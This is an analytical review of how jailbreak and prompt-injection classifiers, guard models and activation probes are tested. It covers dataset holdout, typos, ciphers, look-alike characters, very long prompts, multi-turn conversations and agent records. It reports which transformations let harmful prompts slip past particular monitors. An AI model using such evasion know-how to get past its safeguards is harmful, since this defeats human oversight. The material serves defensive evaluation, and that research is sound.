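Holding out a time period suits an operator with dated logs. The tester trains on everything up to a chosen date and tests on what came later, which is also how the operator will use the classifier. Most public corpora have no useful dates, and a corpus published in 2024 may contain jailbreaks from 2022. For generated prompts, a tester should at least hold out template groups. This stops a classifier from passing by memorising a template, but one that recognises the corpus by its layout will still pass.

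Fomin compared LODO with holding out whole categories. The probe's accuracy on harmful requests dropped from 71.1% under LODO to 44.6% when the whole category was held out, because AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other and holding out the category removes both. Accuracy on jailbreaks and indirect injections dropped by only about one point. It rose by 9.9 points on LLMail, one of the injection datasets, so the probe had apparently learned something from the other two that didn't apply to LLMail. Holding out all five harmless datasets at once raised the false positive rate on them from 5.8% to 9.5%.

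An operator who expects familiar attacks from unfamiliar users therefore needs results from LODO, which holds out one corpus, while an operator who worries about a completely new type of attack needs results from category holdout.

### The gap between cross-validation and LODO

Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models and calculated AUC with both methods:

| | Cross-validation | LODO | Reported gap (points) |
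|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last gap should be about 16.9 points, based on the two AUCs beside it. The four probes look equally good under cross-validation but differ by up to about nine points under LODO. The official test splits that came with some of the datasets also overstated robustness, with an AUC of 0.997 for the Llama probe.

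Accuracy on individual datasets fell by very different amounts. The first column of figures gives the Llama probe's accuracy on official test splits, after training on other examples from the same dataset:

| | Same dataset in training | Dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
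| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The results also depend on the language model that the probe reads. When InjecAgent, a set of attacks planted in tool results, was held out, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen 3.5 2B. On Llama 3.3 70B it caught 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on the layer. Even the 98.9% is hard to interpret, because none of the purely harmless datasets consists of tool calls, so a probe that flagged every tool result would do just as well.

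Could a better training method close the gap? Fomin tried seven, six with Llama 3.1 8B and the last with Gemma:

| Remedy | Change under LODO (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier if a second one can tell the datasets apart | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each example by one over its dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight it by one over the square root of that size | −0.5 |
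| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless examples within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set 22 features that depend on particular datasets to zero | +0.7 |

These changes appear to be in accuracy, so they can't be subtracted directly from a gap in AUC. But the Llama probe's accuracy under LODO was 81.8%, and none of the remedies changed it much. Balancing the classes was barely a separate remedy, since the original probe already used a form of it. Some individual datasets changed much more than the average. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4.

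Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so Fomin concludes that there is overlap between the directions that identify a dataset and those that identify attacks. Some overlap is unavoidable in this benchmark because, if all Mosscap prompts are harmful, a direction that identifies Mosscap prompts also separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### What the gap consists of

A gap between the two methods doesn't show that the classifier relied on shortcuts, because holding out a dataset can also remove the only examples of an attack. Mosscap is the only source of password extraction, so the 20-point drop on it is what one would expect from a classifier that has never seen that attack. Fomin replies that results vary more within a category than between categories. For example, they differ by 48 points between AdvBench and HarmBench, and by 36 points between the indirect injection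 datasets InjecAgent and BIPIA. This supports testing each dataset separately, but it doesn't explain the drop on a dataset that is the only one in its category.

The datasets also differ on what counts as an attack. Deepset's, for example, includes attempts to elicit political bias as well as attempts to override instructions. A classifier trained on part of such a dataset can learn its labelling rule, which may be what an operator with that policy wants. Under LODO, the classifier cannot learn the held-out dataset's rule, and its disagreements with that rule are counted as errors.

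Pooling scores under LODO can also distort AUC, because each dataset's scores come from a different classifier and their scales may not match. Suppose one classifier scores a harmful prompt 0.9 and a harmless one 0.6, and another, tested on a different dataset, scores a harmful prompt 0.5 and a harmless one 0.2. Each ranks its own pair correctly, so AUC is 1 within each dataset. After pooling, the second harmful prompt scores below the first harmless one, and AUC falls to 0.75. Cross-validation also pools scores from several classifiers, but those scores are more comparable because the classifiers are trained on nearly the same mixture of data.

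Fomin had to do some pooling because AUC is undefined for a dataset with only one class. Within the datasets that contain both classes, the raw-activation probe's AUC under LODO ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. The gaps in accuracy don't depend on pooling, because each prediction is compared with a fixed threshold of 0.5. However, they may partly reflect a threshold that has become unsuitable rather than a reduced ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

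The two accuracy columns for the six datasets have a different weakness, which the paper acknowledges: they use different examples. For Mosscap, the first is based on 27,728 prompts from the official test split and the second on 10,114 from the benchmark. For Deepset, the official split has only 116 prompts, so the margin of error is about 7 points and the 2.5-point gap could easily be chance. The better comparison would test both classifiers on the same examples. The tester splits D_i into a training part and a test part T_i, trains one classifier with the training part and one without it, and calculates

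gap_i = M(f_with, T_i) − M(f_without, T_i).

Gaps of 16 to 25 points on thousands of prompts are unlikely to vanish in such a test, but their exact size is uncertain.

To check whether single-class datasets produced the whole effect, Fomin also calculated the gap for mixed datasets alone. It averaged 12.5 points across five of them, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. This is his best reply to the objection. The average is larger than the 8.4-point gap in pooled AUC, although the two may not be in the same unit. He left out BIPIA because 95% of it is harmful, and reports that including it would raise the average to 41.1 points. That figure is inconsistent with his main results. The probe's accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1% under LODO, so the gap there can't exceed 36.9 points, and the average over all six datasets can't exceed about 21.

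The evidence that specific shortcuts cause the gap is weaker. For each feature j from the sparse autoencoder, Fomin compared its weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight after removing each dataset in turn, and took the worst case:

r_j = min over i of (w_j^(−i) / w_j).

He called a feature a shortcut if it lost more than half of its weight when one of the datasets was left out. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most important features for Llama were shortcuts, and 22 of 50 for Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it ranges from 14% to 56% of features as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7. A feature that correctly detects a rare attack would also be called a shortcut if only one dataset contains that attack.

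Removing all 14 features for Llama changed the average AUC from 0.867 to 0.866. If these features had caused the gap, the AUC should have gone up. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information and the classifier uses them instead, and he says he isn't claiming that the shortcuts cause the gap. His results show that cross-validation overestimates performance on new datasets, but not how much of the overestimate comes from shortcuts, unfamiliar attacks or conflicting labels.

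Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, which is a reason to be cautious about his comparisons between the probe and rival products. His main finding goes against a vendor's interest because it makes his own probe look worse, and he has released the code needed to repeat the test.

### Changing one feature at a time

Experiments that alter only the text give more direct evidence of shortcuts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, first trained probes on one harmful corpus and one harmless one, with at most 500 prompts from each. With this training set, a probe can get every label right just by recognising the corpus. The probes had an accuracy above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two corpora. A word-counting classifier also scored mostly above 95%, which shows that the test was easy but not that the probes relied on words.

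They then tried corpora that the probes had never seen. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with Alpaca as the harmless corpus in both cases:

| Harmful corpus in training | Accuracy, same corpora | Dolly, wrongly flagged | Recall, HarmBench | Recall, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Forbidden Questions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

The second probe flagged almost as large a share of Dolly's harmless prompts as of HarmBench's harmful ones. One possible reason is that the probe learned to treat commands as harmless, because Alpaca consists of instructions and Forbidden Questions consists of questions. A larger language model didn't help. The same two probes on Llama 3.1 70B caught 13.0% and 0.5% of HarmBench. All these results use the default threshold, and without AUC it is unclear how much a new threshold would improve them.

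More varied training data may help more. Fomin's probe, which read the same layer of the 8B model but was trained on 16 datasets, caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out. Part of that advantage came from training on the other benchmark, since detection fell to 44.6% when both were held out.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt but keep its grammar, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe that responds to harm should not flag these harmless versions. Across three models and four harmful corpora, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them. The probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench with Llama 3.1 8B flagged 79.4% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts, but 4.0% after GPT-4o also rephrased them.

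This is good evidence that the probes had learned to use sentence structure as a shortcut, though two controls are missing. The experiment did not include rephrased versions of the original harmful prompts, so it can't show whether rephrasing also makes the probes miss real harm. The paper doesn't report whether the test excluded rewrites of training prompts, and a harmless near-copy of a harmful training example is unusually hard to classify. Nor do the results show that every probe works this way, because these were trained without harmless prompts in the style of AdvBench. The obvious next experiment is to add such prompts to the training data.

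Single words can be shortcuts too. The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested finished injection detectors in a similar way, using 113 harmless prompts with words that are common in attacks. The table gives the share that each detector wrongly flagged:

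| | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with attack words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues compare the first two columns and report that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. But those columns use different prompts, and each prompt in the second contains three trigger words. The last two columns give a cleaner comparison. Removing the trigger words lowered Protect AI's rate by 30 points, so the words explain most of its increase. They explain only about 11 of the 49 points for Lakera Guard, so something else about the 113 prompts must explain the rest. For Deepset's detector, the last two columns differ by a single prompt.

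An attack's position in the prompt can also reveal the label. The same paper tested language models that developers had fine-tuned to resist injections, rather than separate classifiers. In these models' training data, attacks tend to come late in the prompt. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, one fine-tuned version of Llama 3 refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90%, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model. Fomin's benchmark may allow the same shortcut, because he placed every BIPIA injection at the end of the text. A tester can check for this by moving the attack to the beginning or middle, and by adding harmless text where the attack would normally be.

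### Classifiers that the tester cannot retrain

LODO requires training a new classifier for every corpus. Most people who test a guard model can't do this, and they often don't know what data its developer used. A public benchmark may have been part of the training set, directly or through copies in other collections. Testers can instead write new prompts and compare the model's results on them with its results on public ones.

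Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this with ten guard models. The 1,300 public prompts came from JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks and a set of ordinary conversations. Young wrote 145 new ones for the study. Accuracy fell for all nine models in the published comparison, five of which are below. The margins in the last column are 95% margins calculated from the sample sizes:

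| | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 ± 7.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 ± 8.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 ± 8.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 ± 8.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 ± 8.6 |

Qwen3Guard's score of 33.8% on the 145 prompts is 49 correct answers, with a 95% interval from 26% to 42% if the prompts are independent. If results within each of the nine categories had a correlation of 0.3, the 145 prompts would give only as much precision as about 26 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 8 to 18 points. Sampling error still couldn't explain a drop of 57 points. For the smaller Granite Guardian, the drop is within the margin of error even if the prompts are independent.

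The two sets also have different shares of harmless prompts. Young's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. (The listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, so one of the counts must be wrong.) Based on the published totals, Qwen3Guard's recall fell from about 90% on public prompts to between 29% and 36% on new ones, so the difference in composition doesn't explain its result.

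It does change the result for the smaller Granite Guardian, which Young describes as generalising best. Its recall was about 50% on the public prompts and between 46% and 53% on the new ones, so it may not have fallen at all. But the model also failed to pass about a third of the harmless prompts. The error rates in the paper imply that it gave no readable verdict on about 38% of the harmful prompts, and in some cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. A small gap is of little use when the classifier already performs this badly on the public prompts.

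### Memorised tests or harder prompts

Young suggests that guard models may have been trained on the public prompts, but writes that the results can't prove it. The suspicion is reasonable, since some of the public jailbreaks had been circulating since 2022 or 2023 and are an obvious choice of training data. But the new prompts differ from the public ones in more than date, because Young chose attack styles that seemed likely to succeed, and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison.

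The results on the public prompts suggest that difficulty matters. Together, the models misjudged 55–57% of the prompts in the two jailbreak collections, compared with 9–28% in the JailbreakBench categories. All of these prompts were public, so publication alone did not make a prompt easy.

A difference in policy could also contribute. Young reports very high agreement between annotators on which prompts an assistant should refuse (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but annotators can agree with each other while a guard model's developer uses a narrower definition. A few of the published examples are attempts to get a refund that a shop's rules don't allow, which a guard model for dangerous content may not be meant to flag.

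To separate memorisation from difficulty, a tester needs a third set of prompts, which are new but no harder than the public ones. Writers could take the public benchmark's categories and instructions and produce fresh requests in the same plain style. People who don't know which prompts are new would then rate both sets, and the tester would match them on difficulty and on whether they violate the guard model's own policy. With recall written as r, the total drop splits into two parts:

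r(public) − r(new, hard) = [r(public) − r(new, plain)] + [r(new, plain) − r(new, hard)].

The first bracket estimates how much recall benefits from the classifier having seen the test prompts, and the second estimates the effect of harder wording. If recall were 90% on the public prompts, 88% on the new plain ones and 34% on the hard ones, memorisation would account for at most a few points of the 56-point fall. If recall on the new plain prompts were instead 40%, memorisation would be the main explanation. With about 200 harmful prompts in each set, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, assuming the prompts are independent.

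The first bracket is reliable only if the two sets are closely matched. A guard model finished before the public benchmark appeared is a useful control because it can't have memorised the benchmark, so it should do equally well on both plain sets. If it does worse on the new set, the writers have accidentally made that set harder, and the tester can subtract the difference from the other models' results. The new prompts also need to stay private. If a tester sends them to a guard model through its developer's online service, the developer may have a copy and could train a later version on them.

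## Testing changes in length, language and format

Prompts from a new source differ from the old ones in many ways at once. To measure the effect of one difference, such as length, a tester can change only that property in existing examples and see which of the classifier's verdicts change.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester runs the classifier on each labelled example twice, once as written and once with the change. Suppose a classifier flags 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts. On the altered versions, it misses 40 that it had flagged and flags 10 that it had missed. The verdict has changed on 5% of the prompts, but recall has dropped by only 3 points, to 87%. With l flags lost and g gained among n harmful prompts,

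change in recall = (g − l) / n

95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √(l + g − (l − g)²/n) / n.

The margin here is 1.4 points. Comparing two separate samples of 1,000 prompts would give a margin of 2.8 points, and halving that without pairing would take about four times as many prompts. Some guard models give different verdicts on the same text, so the tester should run the unaltered prompts a second time to measure how many verdicts change without any alteration.

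Harmless examples need the same changes in length, language and format as harmful ones. A classifier that flags anything unusual will keep its recall on altered harmful prompts, and only its false positive rate on altered harmless prompts will reveal the problem.

A paired test also assumes that the change leaves the label correct. If an altered prompt no longer asks for anything harmful but is still labelled harmful, a classifier that correctly allows it is counted as wrong, which lowers the measured recall. The safest check is to have people label both versions without knowing which is the original, and to drop pairs whose labels differ. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) wrote indirect versions of harmful prompts by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning. If the change is a cipher, the tester should also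 check that the protected language model can decode it, since a message the model can't decode will not produce a harmful answer.

### Typos, disguised words and ciphers

Bassani and Sanchez work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They tested 15 classifiers, 13 of them guard models and two of them versions of the general model Mistral 7B with different prompts. They used 100 plainly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and applied each change only to the keywords, except for the ciphers and the indirect wording. These are the results for two of the guard models, both with about 8 billion parameters:

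| | Llama Guard 3, harmful missed | Llama Guard 3, harmless flagged | Granite Guardian 3, harmful missed | Granite Guardian 3, harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| One wrong letter per keyword | 13% | 2% | 1% | 27% |
| Vowels removed | 22% | 2% | 1% | 59% |
| Look-alike characters | 10% | 21% | 0% | 92% |
| ROT13 cipher | 74% | 3% | 4% | 95% |
| Morse code | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
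| Indirect wording | 32% | not reported | 7% | not reported |

Granite Guardian flagged 92% of harmless prompts written with look-alike characters, and it flagged harmful and harmless ROT13 text almost equally often. It seems to react to the odd spelling rather than the request, which makes it look very robust to typos and disguised words when tested on harmful prompts alone. Its miss rate for indirect wording is low, at 7%, but this is harder to interpret because there are no harmless prompts with indirect wording for comparison.

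Averaged over all 15 classifiers, the miss rate was 7% on the original prompts, 19% with one wrong letter per keyword, 28% with the vowels removed, 30% with indirect wording and 75% with ROT13. The indirectly worded prompts are probably the most worrying, because they are ordinary English that any language model can read. Miss rates on them ranged from 3% to 51%.

The study reports error rates, not the number of verdicts that changed, but the rates put limits on that number. Llama Guard missed one of the 100 harmful prompts without the wrong letters and 13 with them, so its verdict changed on 12 to 14 prompts.

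Bassani and Sanchez also calculated the miss rate if someone could pick the most effective of the five kinds of typo for each prompt. For Llama Guard, this was 20%, compared with 6% to 13% for each kind alone. The higher figure is closer to what an attacker who can retry would achieve, while the lower ones reflect careless typing. They point out that a spelling corrector in front of the classifier might reduce the effect. The tester would then have to test the two together.

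### Translation

Bassani and Sanchez used only English prompts in that study and leave open whether the results apply to other languages. Tonneau and colleagues collected Twitter samples in several languages, but the tweets in each language are different, so differences in the results also reflect what people were discussing.

A paired test would use the same prompts in every language. Translation can soften a threat or make an idiom meaningless, so native speakers should label the translated prompts under the same policy. Testers can also translate each prompt back into English and classify that version. If the classifier flags the original but neither the translation nor the back-translation, the translator may have lost the harmful part. If it flags both English versions but misses the translation, the language is the more likely cause. The harmless prompts need translating too, because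 otherwise a classifier could score well by flagging every text in an unfamiliar language.

### Machine-written text

Who wrote a text can matter as much as how it is spelled. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a self-harm detector built at IBM. They trained it on Reddit posts, labelling those from a forum about suicidal thoughts as self-harm and those from a forum for teenagers as harmless. They then ran it on 20,000 entries from internal logs of prompts and model responses, keeping only entries that five annotators had all labelled the same way. The last column is for a retrained version:

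| | Reddit test posts | Same posts, paraphrased by a model | Logs | Logs, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 69.9% | 36.0% | 93.3% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 97.3% | 30.2% | 82.2% |

The original detector's false positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit, although Zhang and Ren write that false refusals made it almost unusable. Judging from the percentages, only 89 of the 20,000 entries concerned self-harm, and the detector caught 32 of them and raised 74 false alarms. Precision fell sharply because self-harm was so rare. At its Reddit error rates, the detector would have raised about 350 false alarms, and its precision would have been even lower, at about 20%. The larger problem was that it missed 57 of the 89 real cases.

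They propose two explanations: that machine-written text differs from human text, and that people use language models for a much wider range of subjects than the training posts covered. They mention five experiments without numbering them. These appear to be the ones that followed the first run on the logs: a paraphrase test, a similarity check, two retrained detectors and a test on public benchmarks.

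The paraphrase test checks the first explanation by comparing the same posts before and after rewording. When a language model reworded the Reddit test posts, recall dropped by 26 points while the false positive rate barely changed. To check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, Zhang and Ren calculated a similarity score for each pair, and more than 98% of pairs scored above 0.8. However, a high score does not show that the original label still applies. In one published example, the paraphrase left out the passage where the writer describes feeling alone, and the detector's verdict changed from self-harm to harmless, even though the pair scored 0.91. Some of the 26-point drop may therefore come from missing content rather than machine wording.

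Retraining experiments support the second explanation. Zhang and Ren collected log entries that the detector had wrongly flagged, removed duplicates, and added them to the training data as a third, neutral class. The new detector caught 83 of the 89 cases with 18 false alarms. A two-class version that used these log entries in place of the teenagers' posts caught 85 cases with 28 false alarms, so most of the improvement seems to come from the log data rather than the third class.

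The size of that improvement is uncertain for two reasons. Zhang and Ren do not state whether the 20,000 test entries exclude the ones used for retraining. They also do not explain why recall rose so much when all the added examples were harmless, which is surprising. On two public benchmarks, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, the retrained detectors had high accuracy but low precision and recall. Zhang and Ren attribute this to wrong labels and to how few self-harm examples the benchmarks contain.

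### Long inputs

A classifier can miss a harmful request when enough other text surrounds it, even if the wording of the request is unchanged. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and were trained almost entirely on short prompts. The researchers made long test prompts by adding whole code repositories to short requests, and these prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes.

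A probe calculates a score for each token and has to combine these into one score for the prompt. The simplest method takes the mean. Suppose that a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +4 each, that all other tokens score −1, and that the probe flags prompts with a mean above zero. If the prompt contains 100 other tokens, the mean is +1.5 and the probe flags it. If the whole prompt has 900,000 tokens, the mean is

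(100 × 4 − 899,900 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999,

and the probe misses the request, although its tokens score exactly as before.

An attention probe calculates a weighted mean and learns to give the most informative tokens more weight, but a long enough prompt still dilutes a harmful request. If each harmful token had 100 times the weight of any other token, the request would carry 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but about 1% in the long one.

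Taking the highest token score prevents dilution but can cause false alarms, because a long prompt contains more harmless tokens that could score high. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.02% of the time at 200 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens.

Kramár and colleagues tried several compromises. MultiMax has several sets of learned weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. The rolling attention probe calculates a weighted mean within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. They also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, and it produced designs similar to MultiMax. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the run with the lowest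 validation error. These are the main results, along with those for a prompted language model:

| | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
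| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The first and third probes look adequate on short attacks but miss nearly all the long ones, as expected from the arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the attacks, although they write that attention probes flag too much on long inputs. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

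The long and short attacks come from different requests, so this is not strictly a paired test, but all the probes received the same prompts. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, which is enough to establish differences of this size. There seem to be only 61 harmless multi-turn conversations, so the rolling attention probe's 11.5% corresponds to seven conversations, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 22%.

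The rolling attention probe flagged 6.7% of short harmless questions about security, while Flash flagged 14.1%. The probe missed 2.4% of published jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash and 70.5% for the linear probe with a mean. But the rolling attention probe missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 20.7%.

Kramár and colleagues rank the classifiers by a weighted error, which largely hides the failure on long attacks. Their published figures fit a formula that gives 88% of the weight to ordinary harmless prompts and about 9% to five sets of attacks, so the long attacks count for less than 2%. The attention probe that missed 88% of the long attacks has a weighted error of 3.53%, slightly better than the 3.71% of the smaller prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Weighting harmless prompts heavily makes sense when attacks are rare, but an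 attacker can choose to send a long prompt.

The threshold also affects robustness to length. With an earlier weighting that counted misses one fifth as much, the rolling attention probe missed 10.0% of long attacks and AlphaEvolve's probe missed 30.3%, but both flagged fewer long harmless prompts. AlphaEvolve's result doesn't fully test unseen lengths, because the search used some long prompts to score its designs, although the final probe trained on none.

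### Design and training data

Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad robustness requires both a suitable design and varied training data. Either was enough to handle changes in length alone. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute. The rolling attention probe missed 3.0% without training on long prompts. Neither change solved the multi-turn problem, so the argument for needing both depends on handling several kinds of shift at once. The comparison does not include a new design trained on long prompts, which would test the conclusion more directly.

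The attention probe did about as well as the best new designs on a set of public classification tasks where the training and test data came from the same source, so tests without a shift would not have shown the difference between designs.

Combining a probe with a prompted model gave the lowest error. The probe classifies a prompt alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Used separately, the rolling attention probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. The combination sent Flash a small share of the prompts, which the paper gives as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The paper also reports that a combination can beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Kramár and colleagues also compared thresholds on the test data, so the best combination may do slightly worse on new prompts.

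### Several turns and retrieved documents

The multi-turn attacks in the Gemini study are synthetic conversations that start harmlessly and become openly malicious over several turns. The rolling attention probe's miss rate was 18 points higher on them than on short attacks, while Flash's was only 5 points higher. The probes were trained on just 41 multi-turn attacks, so adding more might help. The linear probe that uses the highest moving average missed only 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

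These conversations differ from the short attacks in content as well as in the number of turns. To isolate the effect of the number of turns, a tester could take a single harmful request and place harmless turns before it, or spread its parts over several messages. The label then applies to the whole conversation, so the classifier has to receive all of it. Each part may be harmless by itself, so a classifier that checks one message at a time could label every message correctly and still miss the attack.

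Assistants that look up documents before answering add another kind of surrounding text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests this with a paired design. For response classifiers, it keeps the user's question x and the model's answer y fixed, adds k retrieved documents, and counts how often

g(x, y) ≠ g(x + k documents, y),

where g is the guardrail's verdict. A single document changed a significant share of the verdicts, but further documents changed few more. In the corresponding test of prompt classifiers, some models showed increases of only 0.7–1.5% as the number of documents grew. The paper infers that length is probably not the main cause. This does not contradict the Gemini results, which involved a different kind of classifier and far longer inputs.

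Counting changed verdicts does not show whether the new verdicts are worse. The tester also needs labels, and should check whether the added document itself contains harmful instructions, which could make the new verdict correct. Repeating the test with an irrelevant document of the same length would help separate the effect of the document's content from the effect of adding any document.

### Agent records and unfamiliar formats

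An AI agent leaves a record of its tool calls and their results, which looks very different from a chat message. The same attempt to leak private data could appear as a user's request or as one step in such a record. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, trained a guard model to handle both. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, records of one agent, and records of several agents working together. They then used all the versions to train Qwen3Guard 0.6B, a small guard model. These are F1 scores on three benchmarks with formats or policies that the new model had not trained on:

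| | ATBench (agent records) | PolicyGuardBench (policy violations) | DynaBench (user-defined policies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

Qwen3Guard's scores are very low for a model with an F1 of 85.2 on WildGuard's test prompts. The larger 4-billion-parameter version did no better on agent records, scoring 8.3. Specialised models did well on the format they were built for, but one of them, PolicyGuard, scored only 7.1 on agent records. On ordinary prompts and responses, UniGuard's F1 was on average only 0.35 points below Qwen3Guard's.

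Most of UniGuard's improvement came from training on the rewritten examples, which alone raised the average F1 on the three benchmarks from 23.6 to 55.7. Adding two training objectives raised it to 68.7. One brings the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats closer together, and the other penalises confidence that doesn't match how reliably the model classifies the case across formats. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 43 points to 8, which matters if an operator uses the model's confidence to decide which cases to send to a human reviewer.

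These benchmarks differ in their cases and sometimes their policies as well as their format, so the fall from 85.2 to 9.8 does not measure the effect of format alone. UniGuard had also trained on agent records, though not in ATBench's layout. If half of ATBench's records are harmful, UniGuard's F1 there is no better than it would get by flagging every record. Determining whether it can distinguish harmful records from harmless ones would require its recall and false positive rate.

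Pham and colleagues' rewritten cases would suit a paired test, which would count how often a classifier's verdict on a prompt changes when the same case appears as a conversation or an agent record. People would have to label every version first, since a harmful prompt can lead to a harmless response, and a rewritten record might show an agent that refused. In the closest published result, which compares the classifiers' internal representations, an example's nearest match was another version of the same case 3.0% of the time for Qwen3Guard and 43.1% for UniGuard. This suggests UniGuard depends less on format, but two versions with similar representations can still get different verdicts.

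## Testing several filters in sequence

Operators often run several safety classifiers on the same traffic. In such a stack, any one filter can block a text. Adding a filter can therefore lower the miss rate by catching harmful texts that the others miss, but it can also raise the false positive rate by blocking harmless texts that the others allow. The size of both changes depends on how often the filters make mistakes on the same texts, which separate tests of the filters don't show.

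### The multiplication argument

The usual argument for a stack multiplies the miss rates. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful texts and their misses are independent, both will miss the same text 1% of the time. For n filters with miss rates p_1 to p_n and false positive rates f_1 to f_n, the argument gives

stack miss rate = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

stack false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f_1)(1 − f_2)…(1 − f_n).

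*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents these rules as a short program and explains where they fail. Filters built from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs. Filters can also fail on the same language. If a prompt filter can't process transliterated Telugu, the response filter probably can't either, so multiplying miss rates measured in English gives little information about a deployment in India.

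For two filters there is an exact formula that doesn't assume independence:

joint miss rate = p_1 p_2 + φ √(p_1(1 − p_1) p_2(1 − p_2)).

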